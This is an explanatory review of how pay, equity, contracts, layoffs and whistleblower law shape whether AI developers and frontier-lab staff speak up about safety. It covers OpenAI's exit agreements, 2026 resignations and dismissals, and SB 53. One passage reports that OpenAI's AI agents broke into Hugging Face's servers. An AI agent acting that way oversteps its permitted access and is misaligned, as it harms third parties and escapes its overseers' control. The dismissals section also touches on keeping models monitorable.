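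That last result seems to count against the idea that people with less power keep quiet, but it is difficult to interpret. White men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones each made up more than a quarter of the sample, so the survey cannot properly separate the effects of race, sex and region. It also did not measure job security, and a software engineer in an African city may have better prospects in the local job market than a White engineer has in London.

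Olson and colleagues also found that people who often gave their views to senior colleagues tended to report that those views influenced the product (a correlation of 0.585, where 1 would be a perfect match). People may speak up where managers listen, as the rule predicts, or managers may eventually give way to people who keep asking. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these explanations. Confident people may also overestimate how often they speak up and how much it achieves.

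### Resistance that managers don't see

An engineer who fears an argument with the boss can do the work badly instead. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents was told to build a system that got around spam filters, and deliberately built a poor one. Another only pretended to complete a task. The second respondent had decent savings and could afford to drop the client, but was still terrified of confronting the person who paid them.

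Other engineers worked more slowly while they looked for a new job, or moved to another project without trying to stop the first. Many turned down job offers or dropped out of interviews. This is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but the company learns very little from it. One respondent regretted refusing a contract because the company hired someone else, and thought it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do a bad job.

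Some staff raise a problem but disguise their ethical reasons. A machine learning researcher worried that a project to identify people in pictures by their faces could lead to surveillance. He told managers that the team was too understaffed for it and steered them towards checking whether two pictures showed the same person. Kate, an ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach can work very well when the safer design is also cheaper or better. But it gives staff no argument when safety costs money, and managers may never learn that there was an ethical concern.

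Open refusal sometimes achieves more. An engineer on hospital software told a manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. He had more leverage than most developers because the hospital could not easily dismiss the danger to patients as personal preference.

Quiet resistance makes it harder to tell whether job insecurity silences developers. Researchers who ask only about spoken objections would count the person who sabotaged the spam tool as having stayed silent. A manager would see a slow or incompetent engineer and might give the task to someone better. Bad work on a safety test is more dangerous than an open refusal, because the company may believe the test was done properly.

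### Cuts to responsible AI teams

The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 showed ethics staff that whole teams could disappear. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine learning ethics team that November, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, and in early 2023 the company laid off the rest. In November 2023 Meta also split up its Responsible AI team, moving most of its members to work on generative AI.

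These cuts suggest that executives considered some of this work dispensable when they needed to save money or move faster. They don't show that the companies were punishing anyone for objecting. Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time, and it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI that sets company-wide rules. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI jobs in design, policy and work with users, where they exist at all, are often "fragile and lack job security". Companies tend to prioritize engineers who build the core models.

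Studies from 2024 and 2025 in the same review report new dedicated posts in responsible AI, but staff still described much smaller teams than those building products. There seems to be no public count of how many such posts companies have created or cut since 2023, so it is hard to say whether the field has recovered from the layoffs.

The best-known changes in 2026 were reorganisations. In August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to the part of the company that handles public policy and lobbying. Some inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving in July, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over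 the role, according to Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) explains that OpenAI disputes this and says it still has the team, which assesses catastrophic risks from models.

A move of this kind can make objections less effective, and so lower p, even if the staff keep the same pay and job security. Ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study relied on knowing which engineers would listen and which managers could find the time. A team that moves away from the model builders may have to build those relationships again, and its new boss may have different priorities.

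### Has the weaker job market made developers quieter?

No study seems to have tested this, though beginners are worried about finding work. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some students said the job market had become harder because AI was replacing the junior developer jobs that new graduates used to apply for. But students have no employer to object to yet, and the study did not examine whether anxiety would make them keep quiet at work.

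There is good reason to expect that the risk of losing a job keeps some developers from raising concerns. Suppose a developer earns $10,000 a month and thinks that objecting carries a one in ten chance of dismissal. If finding an equal job takes one month, the expected loss is $1,000. If it takes six months, the expected loss is $6,000. A developer who values the expected benefit of objecting at $3,000 would object if the search took one month but not if it took six. One who values it at $500 would stay silent in both cases, and one who values it at $20,000 would object in both. A bad job market should therefore mainly silence people who were already close to undecided.

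A weak job market also makes a threat to resign less believable, which gives managers less reason to listen. The engineer who resigned over the insurance feature recalled that after the 2008 financial crash, every developer he knew who lost a job found another within a week or two. He thought this gave developers a duty to be "sticks in the mud about ethics". His argument depends on jobs being easy to find, and he made it before the AI-related cuts of 2025 and 2026.

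Deng and colleagues describe a study based on interviews with 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The practitioners thought that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important, even though 2023 was a year of heavy layoffs. This is some evidence against the idea that job risk keeps developers quiet, but it concerns how important people consider AI ethics, not whether they would risk a job over it. The interviews also came too early to capture the job market of 2025 and 2026.

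Researchers could test this better by following the same developers over several years and recording their objections as they made them, for example in the written comments on a product review. They could then compare teammates whom dismissal would affect differently, such as engineers on employer-sponsored visas and engineers with permanent residence. If the visa holders' objections fell more than their colleagues' after a round of layoffs, fear of losing a job would be the most likely explanation. Companies already hold most of the necessary records, but they have little incentive to let outsiders see them.

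## How do pay, shares and contract terms affect what frontier lab staff say and do?

Most of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study stood to lose a salary. Researchers at frontier labs often also hold equity, which is shares or share-like rights whose value rises with the company's. Equity means staff lose more money if they are dismissed, and it gives them a personal interest in fast growth, but it can also make them rich enough to quit.

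### How equity works

Labs promise shares to the researchers they hire and hand them over in stages. Shares "vest" when they become the researcher's property, and technology companies commonly spread this over four years. Someone who leaves normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Most companies also set a minimum period before any shares vest. At Anthropic, it was six months in September 2026, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article about a researcher who left before the six months were up.

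Staff have to sell their vested shares to get money from them. Google's staff can do this on the stock market, but staff at a private company usually have to wait until it arranges a sale to investors. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in such a sale, at a $500 billion valuation. A company that decides who may take part in these sales keeps some power over former employees who still hold shares.

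Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab gives a researcher shares worth $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, and that the share price triples in the first two. The researcher now has $6 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested ones. A rival offering the same starting package would pay only $2 million over the next two years, so moving would cost the researcher $4 million. In the speaking-up rule, the loss from dismissal is now much larger. A safety delay that lowered the company's value by 3 per cent would also cost the researcher $360,000, a loss that a colleague paid only in salary would not face.

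But after selling the $6 million in vested shares, the researcher could live without the job for a very long time. Equity should therefore give staff the strongest reason to stay just before shares vest or a sale takes place, and a weaker one afterwards. If so, resignations over safety should become more common after large share sales, but nobody seems to have compared the dates of the resignations and the sales.

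Employees' financial interest in growth also varies between labs. A delayed model barely affects the share price of Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. A disaster would also hurt shareholders, so an employee who owns shares and expects a disaster has a financial reason to want precautions.

Contracts can also restrict where staff can work after they leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year after leaving, while continuing to pay them. Almost all such agreements are unenforceable in California, so a researcher in San Francisco can threaten to join a rival more convincingly than a colleague in London can.

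### Does pay change what people believe?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said in an interview in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the majority's opinion and people's incentives both shape which views seem reasonable inside a lab. He was therefore not surprised that each company had concluded that humanity would benefit if that company won the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. "That's the conclusion that is incentivized", he said.

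Experiments on bargaining suggest that having a stake in a dispute changes how people read the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn a bonus for correctly predicting what a judge would award. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned their roles afterwards. The experimenters had assigned the roles, so the plaintiffs and defendants did not differ in character or experience. But the stakes were small and the session was short, while lab staff argue about AI risk for years with colleagues who disagree.

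A rival explanation is that labs hire people who already believe that AI is coming soon and that a careful company should build it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, seems to fit this explanation better than the idea that money makes staff complacent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes public statements he made while still employed there. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

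Pay could still affect whether staff think their own work at the lab does good. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best. Someone can accept that the technology is extremely dangerous and keep a very well-paid job by believing that the world is safer with them in that job. This belief may be true, and many people would hold it without the pay, but equity gives them a reason not to examine it too closely.

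The average opinion at a lab can also change when people who disagree leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Four months after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo told Goldman that he estimated about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of AGI and only about 16 remained by August 2024. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate crucial.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to survey the same people before they joined a lab, after they joined, and again after a large change in the value of their shares. Pay would be the more likely cause if their opinions changed with the share price, and selection would be more likely if new staff arrived with the same opinions as existing staff. No such study seems to exist, so the best available evidence is how staff have responded to particular offers and threats.

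### Raises at DeepMind and exit agreements at OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the founders had turned down about twice as much money from Facebook, whose chief executive would not accept an independent ethics board. Google accepted one, but it met only once, in 2015. The founders grew worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away in 2017. Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

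The raises Google gave DeepMind's founders probably did not buy their agreement. Google owned DeepMind, so the founders could not have taken the company with them however little they were paid. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that talks about more independence had gone on for years before Google ended them, so the founders evidently kept seeking it despite the raises. They had also given up half of a possible fortune for the sake of an ethics board and were unlikely to abandon it in return for a raise. The money may have mattered more to the staff, who had no part in the negotiations but could have left one at a time.

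OpenAI's contracts put pressure on people who had already decided to leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, an unusual threat because vested shares are pay for work already done. The researcher in the example above would have risked losing $6 million by refusing.

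Obsolete's *End of an Era* dates the practice to at least 2019 and says it came to light only because Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave Piper the details. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. After Piper's article, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and it released most former employees from their promises. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about the clause.

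OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it had no reason to do so against people who signed, so we can't infer much about the threat's effect from this. The agreement is the clearest evidence on this subject that money can keep people silent. In most cases, researchers have to guess why someone kept quiet, but here the contract stated the financial penalty for speaking out. Nobody can tell how many former employees had something critical to say, because the agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

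In June 2024, the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked the labs for four commitments. The labs would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested benefits to punish critics. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would also support a culture of open criticism, and would not retaliate against staff who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed.

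Seven people signed by name, six of whom had already left the lab they were writing about. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that OpenAI was removing the harshest language from its agreements and had opened an anonymous hotline. The fourth request is the hardest for any lab to grant because it would let employees decide for themselves when a secret was too dangerous to keep, and they might misjudge this or reveal something useful to a rival.

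### Resignations from 2024 to 2026

A lab can also offer money to departing staff. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he thought the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". He was on good terms with the company, but the offer still gave him a reason to be polite about it, without any threat.

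Tom Cunningham, an economist, also left OpenAI because of limits on publishing, in September 2025. Wired first reported the story that December. eWeek's summary, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, says Cunningham wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that his team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Landymore's *Closed Book* adds that four people told Wired the company had become more guarded about publishing research that showed AI harming the economy, and that at least two members of the team had left. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff afterwards that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them.

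The account rests mainly on unnamed sources and a message that the public has not seen in full. Companies also have ordinary reasons to be selective about what they publish. But the case shows that staff can lose out by staying silent, even when dismissal is not a concern. An economist who cannot publish unwelcome findings loses part of what makes the job worth having, and a large share grant makes up for this only if the economist cares mostly about money. Cunningham now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models. Organisations like METR give researchers an alternative to joining a rival lab or being unemployed, although they cannot match a lab's equity.

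Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes a week in February 2026 in which several senior people left the labs. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter saying that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected the promise to weaken because advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". Kokotajlo made a similar argument about the opinions of OpenAI's employees.

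The same article counts two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the week's departures. Both posted friendly farewells, and Musk suggested he had pushed them out, so their departures are poor evidence of a trend in ethical resignations. The article also mentions Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised, and outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

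Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best-documented case of someone giving up equity. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training, wrote on X that he was leaving the industry and that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. He told NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that he was concerned because he had seen how quickly the systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them safely. His announcement had over 115 million views within about a day.

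Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the common suspicion that warnings about AI are advertising for its power. He could easily have waited for the shares, and giving them up showed that he meant what he said.

But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. If frightening predictions did raise the value of AI companies, he could still profit from them. If they led to a slowdown instead, he would probably lose money, which makes his warning more credible. His OpenAI shares may also have helped him afford to leave and give up shares in another employer. Mills notes that people who resigned over safety earlier, particularly from Google, left after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested.

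A handful of public resignations cannot show which effect is stronger across a lab, because the public rarely hears from people who wanted to resign but stayed for the money, or from people who left quietly and kept their shares.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how, in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

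OpenAI first said that an internal investigation had confirmed that three researchers it had dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not say what information they had mishandled.

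The researchers give their side in Korbak, Wang and Balesni; in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies; and in posts on X. Their explanations differ from person to person.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the July incident. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave him no examples. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was working out its policies as it went.

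Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still check their reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He says the company accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about his work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

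Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared mixed with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She reported it to the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say the company never raised it with them.

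The two sides disagree mainly about whether the researchers' conduct was allowed. The researchers accept that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders and that Wang opened the email. If the rules were still changing, as the researchers say, they and OpenAI could sincerely disagree about whether those rules were broken. Balesni goes further and calls OpenAI's stated reasons a pretext. Testing that claim would require knowing how OpenAI treated employees outside safety who handled information in a similar way. The company has those records, but they aren't public. METR declined to comment to NPR. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

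OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which cites The Information. Aschenbrenner had written a memo criticising the company's security. He said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than just warned (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

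A lab needs to keep secrets from rivals and foreign intelligence services, and it cannot let each employee decide which ones matter. But unclear rules deter more than clear ones, because cautious people avoid saying anything that might be forbidden. An employee who knows exactly which documents METR may read can talk about those freely. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access, and to keep its models monitorable. OpenAI shared with NPR an internal memo in which one of its research leaders "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

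At the end of the month, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

The researchers' warning that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues is plausible, but the researchers are parties to the dispute and no longer work at the company. There seems to be no public survey of a representative sample of lab staff on whether they trust internal reporting channels. The anonymous signatures of 2024 suggest that some people at OpenAI did not feel safe, and Hubinger's remarks suggest that at least one senior person at Anthropic does. Companies could easily survey their own staff and publish the results, including how many people reported a concern and what happened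 to them afterwards.

### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an organisation has broken the law, but many of the concerns lab staff raise are about dangers that no law forbids.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars companies that train the largest AI models from punishing covered employees who report a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also bars these companies from using contracts to prevent such reports. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage through certain routes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Employees are protected even if they are mistaken, as long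 as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern.

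The Act covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. It excludes contractors and may exclude a pre-training researcher such as Coxon. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators.

| What the person did | Would SB 53 protect it? |
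|---|---|
| A risk evaluator tells the attorney general that the company skipped a test its published safety framework requires (invented case) | Yes |
| Korbak discussed an incident with METR | Probably not, because METR is not a listed recipient |
| Coxon warned the public that labs are racing | Probably not, because the danger was general and the audience was the public |
| Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT | No |
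| Cunningham objected to limits on economic research | No |

The invented case counts as a legal breach because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A promise that was once voluntary can therefore give an employee legal protection, although people may disagree about what the promise meant. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, which the company disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which would leave staff with less to report.

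California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. Federal law protects reports about particular subjects, such as fraud against investors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had not broken a law. Employees could not sign these rights away. The bill would give little protection to someone who objected to advertisements or to economic research going unpublished.

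The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It also protects contractors, former employees and job applicants, but it gives little practical help to a researcher employed in San Francisco. People can normally go public only after the authorities have failed to act, or if the danger is imminent or obvious.

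DeepMind's staff in London come under British law, which is broader in that it protects workers who report something they reasonably believe is likely to endanger someone's health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. They must also reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. A DeepMind researcher who told a manager that a lawful release was likely to get people hurt could therefore claim protection, though this would be much harder if the researcher had told a newspaper instead.

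## When do companies reward their teams for safety work?

Whistleblower law helps staff once a dispute has begun, but most safety practices never cause one. Teams that drop these practices do so earlier, while planning what they have time for. Whether a team keeps a practice at that stage depends largely on what the company counts as success and who bears the consequences of a delay.

### How a test loses its place in the schedule

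Suppose a retailer's executives tell the team adding a chatbot to its shopping app to launch by the end of June and raise sales by 2 per cent. A fairness test that is not part of the target has to compete for time with features that are. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), an interview study of ethics staff at technology companies, reports that product teams usually set goals two weeks to three months ahead, while ethics staff want to plan much further ahead. Product teams often think about ethics only at the end, when the cheapest fixes are no longer possible.

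Promotions go to people who meet delivery targets. For *I Don’t Know If We’re Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who do privacy work on AI products. A technical lead told them that developers who do this work properly finish less of everything else and "get promoted slower than their peers". An engineer said that managers always rewarded fast delivery, which made privacy an afterthought.

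If the team runs the test anyway and finds a fault, the product manager usually decides whether to delay. An applied scientist who joined a major project three months before launch told Ahlawat and colleagues, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Several ethics staff nevertheless thought that product managers should have the final say, because they also have to make the product useful and affordable. This is reasonable, but a delay hurts the product manager most.

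In a hypothetical example, delaying a launch by two weeks for a safety test would cost a retailer $300,000 in sales. Launching without the test carries a 10 per cent chance of a fault that costs $5 million in refunds and legal fees, an expected loss of $500,000. If the test would catch the fault, the company should wait. But the product manager gets a $40,000 bonus only if the product launches by the end of June, and the delay would push it into July. A fault discovered later might cost the manager $100,000 in missed promotions, an expected loss of $10,000. Compared with waiting, launching on time therefore earns the manager $30,000 on average and costs the company $200,000.

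Here the employer also loses when the team skips the test, although competition between companies can make skipping a test profitable for an employer. The employer could avoid this by moving the bonus deadline to mid-July for any team that runs the test. Some ethics staff had tried something similar by agreeing on shared performance targets with product teams. They said this made the teams cooperate more consistently, but Ahlawat and colleagues did not measure whether it changed any launches.

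Fixing a fault also takes engineers, and ethics teams rarely have any to lend. Product teams therefore tend to choose quick fixes, such as a list of blocked words. One company rushed out a blocklist before it publicly demonstrated a new product, and the blocklist broke other systems.

### Arguments that persuade managers

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. Five of the companies had at least 80,000 employees. Most interviewees were engineers or product managers working on AI ethics, and five did this work as contractors or volunteers.

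Teams had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix, unlike a new measurement, might interfere with someone's targets. One team got a fairness measure added to the system its company uses to compare versions of a product, but found it harder to get people to act on the results.

Legal risk was the most effective argument for changing a product. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Existing or expected laws had led some companies to create whole teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer. A manager can learn from a legal argument who might act against the company and what that could cost. Most other warnings about AI concern uncertain harms to people outside the company, which are hard to compare with a sales forecast.

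Arguments about product quality were also persuasive. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is harder to sell to businesses, so reducing these faults helps the product team meet its own targets. Some ethics staff used this argument to avoid a debate about values, while others sincerely believed that a fairer product was a better one. During elections or public scandals, managers gave ethics staff unusual freedom to change products. That freedom was temporary, but its results could last. For example, one engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content grew into a permanent project.

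The paper's title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Ethics staff could do little about a problem that carried no legal risk and was costly to fix. In such cases, a product manager working on fairness said, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Another interviewee wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because so few users would see it. Fixing harms to small groups is hard to justify as an improvement in product quality because it barely changes a product's overall numbers.

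These interviews took place before the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 became law. Lawyers can now cite more rules, including some on catastrophic risks, so legal arguments should work for more kinds of safety practice than they did in 2023. Legal arguments still would not have helped the engineer who wanted to promote local civic content.

Legal worries can also lead managers to the wrong solution. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned different arguments to business decision-makers who were considering using AI for hiring and lending. Those who read that bias in algorithms is inescapable expected more lawsuits and bad publicity, and were more likely to abandon the AI in favour of human review, even when the AI treated men and women, and different races, more equally than the existing process did. Arguments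 that emphasised the comparison with the existing process had the opposite effect.

This is good evidence that arguments can change managers' decisions, although a decision in a case study has no consequences for the manager. A manager who fears a lawsuit may choose the option that is easiest to defend in court, which isn't always the one that harms the fewest people.

### What privacy and security work can teach

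Privacy work has been subject to a strict law since 2018, when the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Companies far outside Europe also follow it. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies about what encouraged or discouraged their privacy work. Nineteen mentioned complying with laws and company policies, nine mentioned business interests such as standing out from competitors, and only five mentioned a personal sense of responsibility. These counts don't measure how strongly each factor affected them.

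Legal requirements led teams to work on privacy, but also gave people a reason to do no more than the law required. Six practitioners described compliance rules as an obstacle to further privacy work. When a lead designer argued for better privacy, colleagues answered that the product already complied with the law. Five others said they did not consider privacy in their own work because another team, such as the legal department, was responsible for it. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had taken part in discussions about privacy, so the average developer probably does even less to protect it.

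Seven practitioners said that privacy work conflicted with their career incentives, but one software engineer complained that cautious colleagues could use privacy to block new designs because it was so hard to argue against. Compliance rules can strengthen the position of anyone who invokes them, even someone who is wrong about the risk.

Research on software security suggests that rewards alone aren't enough to get developers to adopt security practices. Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists and identified 33 factors that could lead developers to do so. The study uses a general model of behaviour in which people do something only if they are able to, have the opportunity, and want to do it more than the alternatives. A bonus helps only with the last condition. A developer who wants to fix a security hole may still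 lack the skill, the time, or a tool that fits into their normal work.

Larios-Vargas and colleagues also cite earlier research that found developers often ignore security unless their employer or users demand it. Their list of 33 factors is useful for working out why a particular team skips security checks, but it comes from interviews, which cannot establish which factor matters most.

### What ethics policies cost start-ups

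For *Ethical AI development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI start-ups between January and March 2021 to find out whether the firms had ever lost anything because of their ethical principles. They received 225 responses, a 6 per cent response rate, and their main results cover 160 of the firms. The firms had an average of 36 employees, and most were in North America or Europe.

Ninety-three of the 160 start-ups had a set of ethical AI principles, and more than half of those had given something up to follow them. Two in five had turned down business because of their principles, about a third had stopped using some of their training data, and ten had dismissed an employee. Most of the evidence on job security concerns people who fear dismissal for insisting on safety, but at these ten firms, a developer would have risked their job by ignoring the company's principles.

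Some start-ups were much more likely than others to take these steps. The table shows the percentage-point difference between start-ups with and without each type of experience, adjusted for size, location and the kinds of firm that responded.

| | Number of start-ups (of 160) | Shares data with a large technology firm | Has had to adapt to the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ethical AI principles | 93 | +23 | +24 |
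| Turned down business | 37 | +23 | No clear link reported |
| Dropped training data | 33 | +15 | +18 |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | +10 | No clear link reported |

These estimates are imprecise. The 23-point difference in having principles could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 39 points, and the model explains only about 3 per cent of the variation between firms. Only start-ups with principles were asked about the costly steps, so some of the differences in the lower rows probably arise because firms with partners or GDPR experience were more likely to have principles.

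A large technology firm may share data only with start-ups that take ethics seriously, to protect itself from liability. Ethical start-ups would then be rewarded with data they could not get elsewhere. But the technology firm may instead teach its partners about ethics, or start-ups that already have principles may look for such partners. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. They also recorded only whether a start-up had taken a costly step, not how much business it lost.

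Investors do not seem to reward an ethics policy by itself. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports a larger survey with 376 responses, an 8 per cent response rate. Having a policy was not associated with more funding, but turning down business, dropping data and hiring programmers from minorities were. Investors may see these steps as a better sign of a well-run company than a policy, which anyone can write. However, a start-up that expects more money can also more easily refuse a customer, which would produce the same association even if investors did not care about ethics.

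### Better data, rewards and reminders

An experiment can show what would happen if a company changed its developers' incentives, which a survey cannot. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 machine learning engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the kind of information found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course, and 60 were freelancers. Each algorithm made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the experimenters knew.

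The experimenters randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received representative data, and the second received data skewed against women. The third received the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received what the third group received, plus a short, plain guide to correcting the problem.

The size of the reward also varied within these groups. According to the experiment's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), students had either a high or a low accuracy threshold for passing the assignment and could earn more or less extra credit for the same improvement. The freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses based on accuracy.

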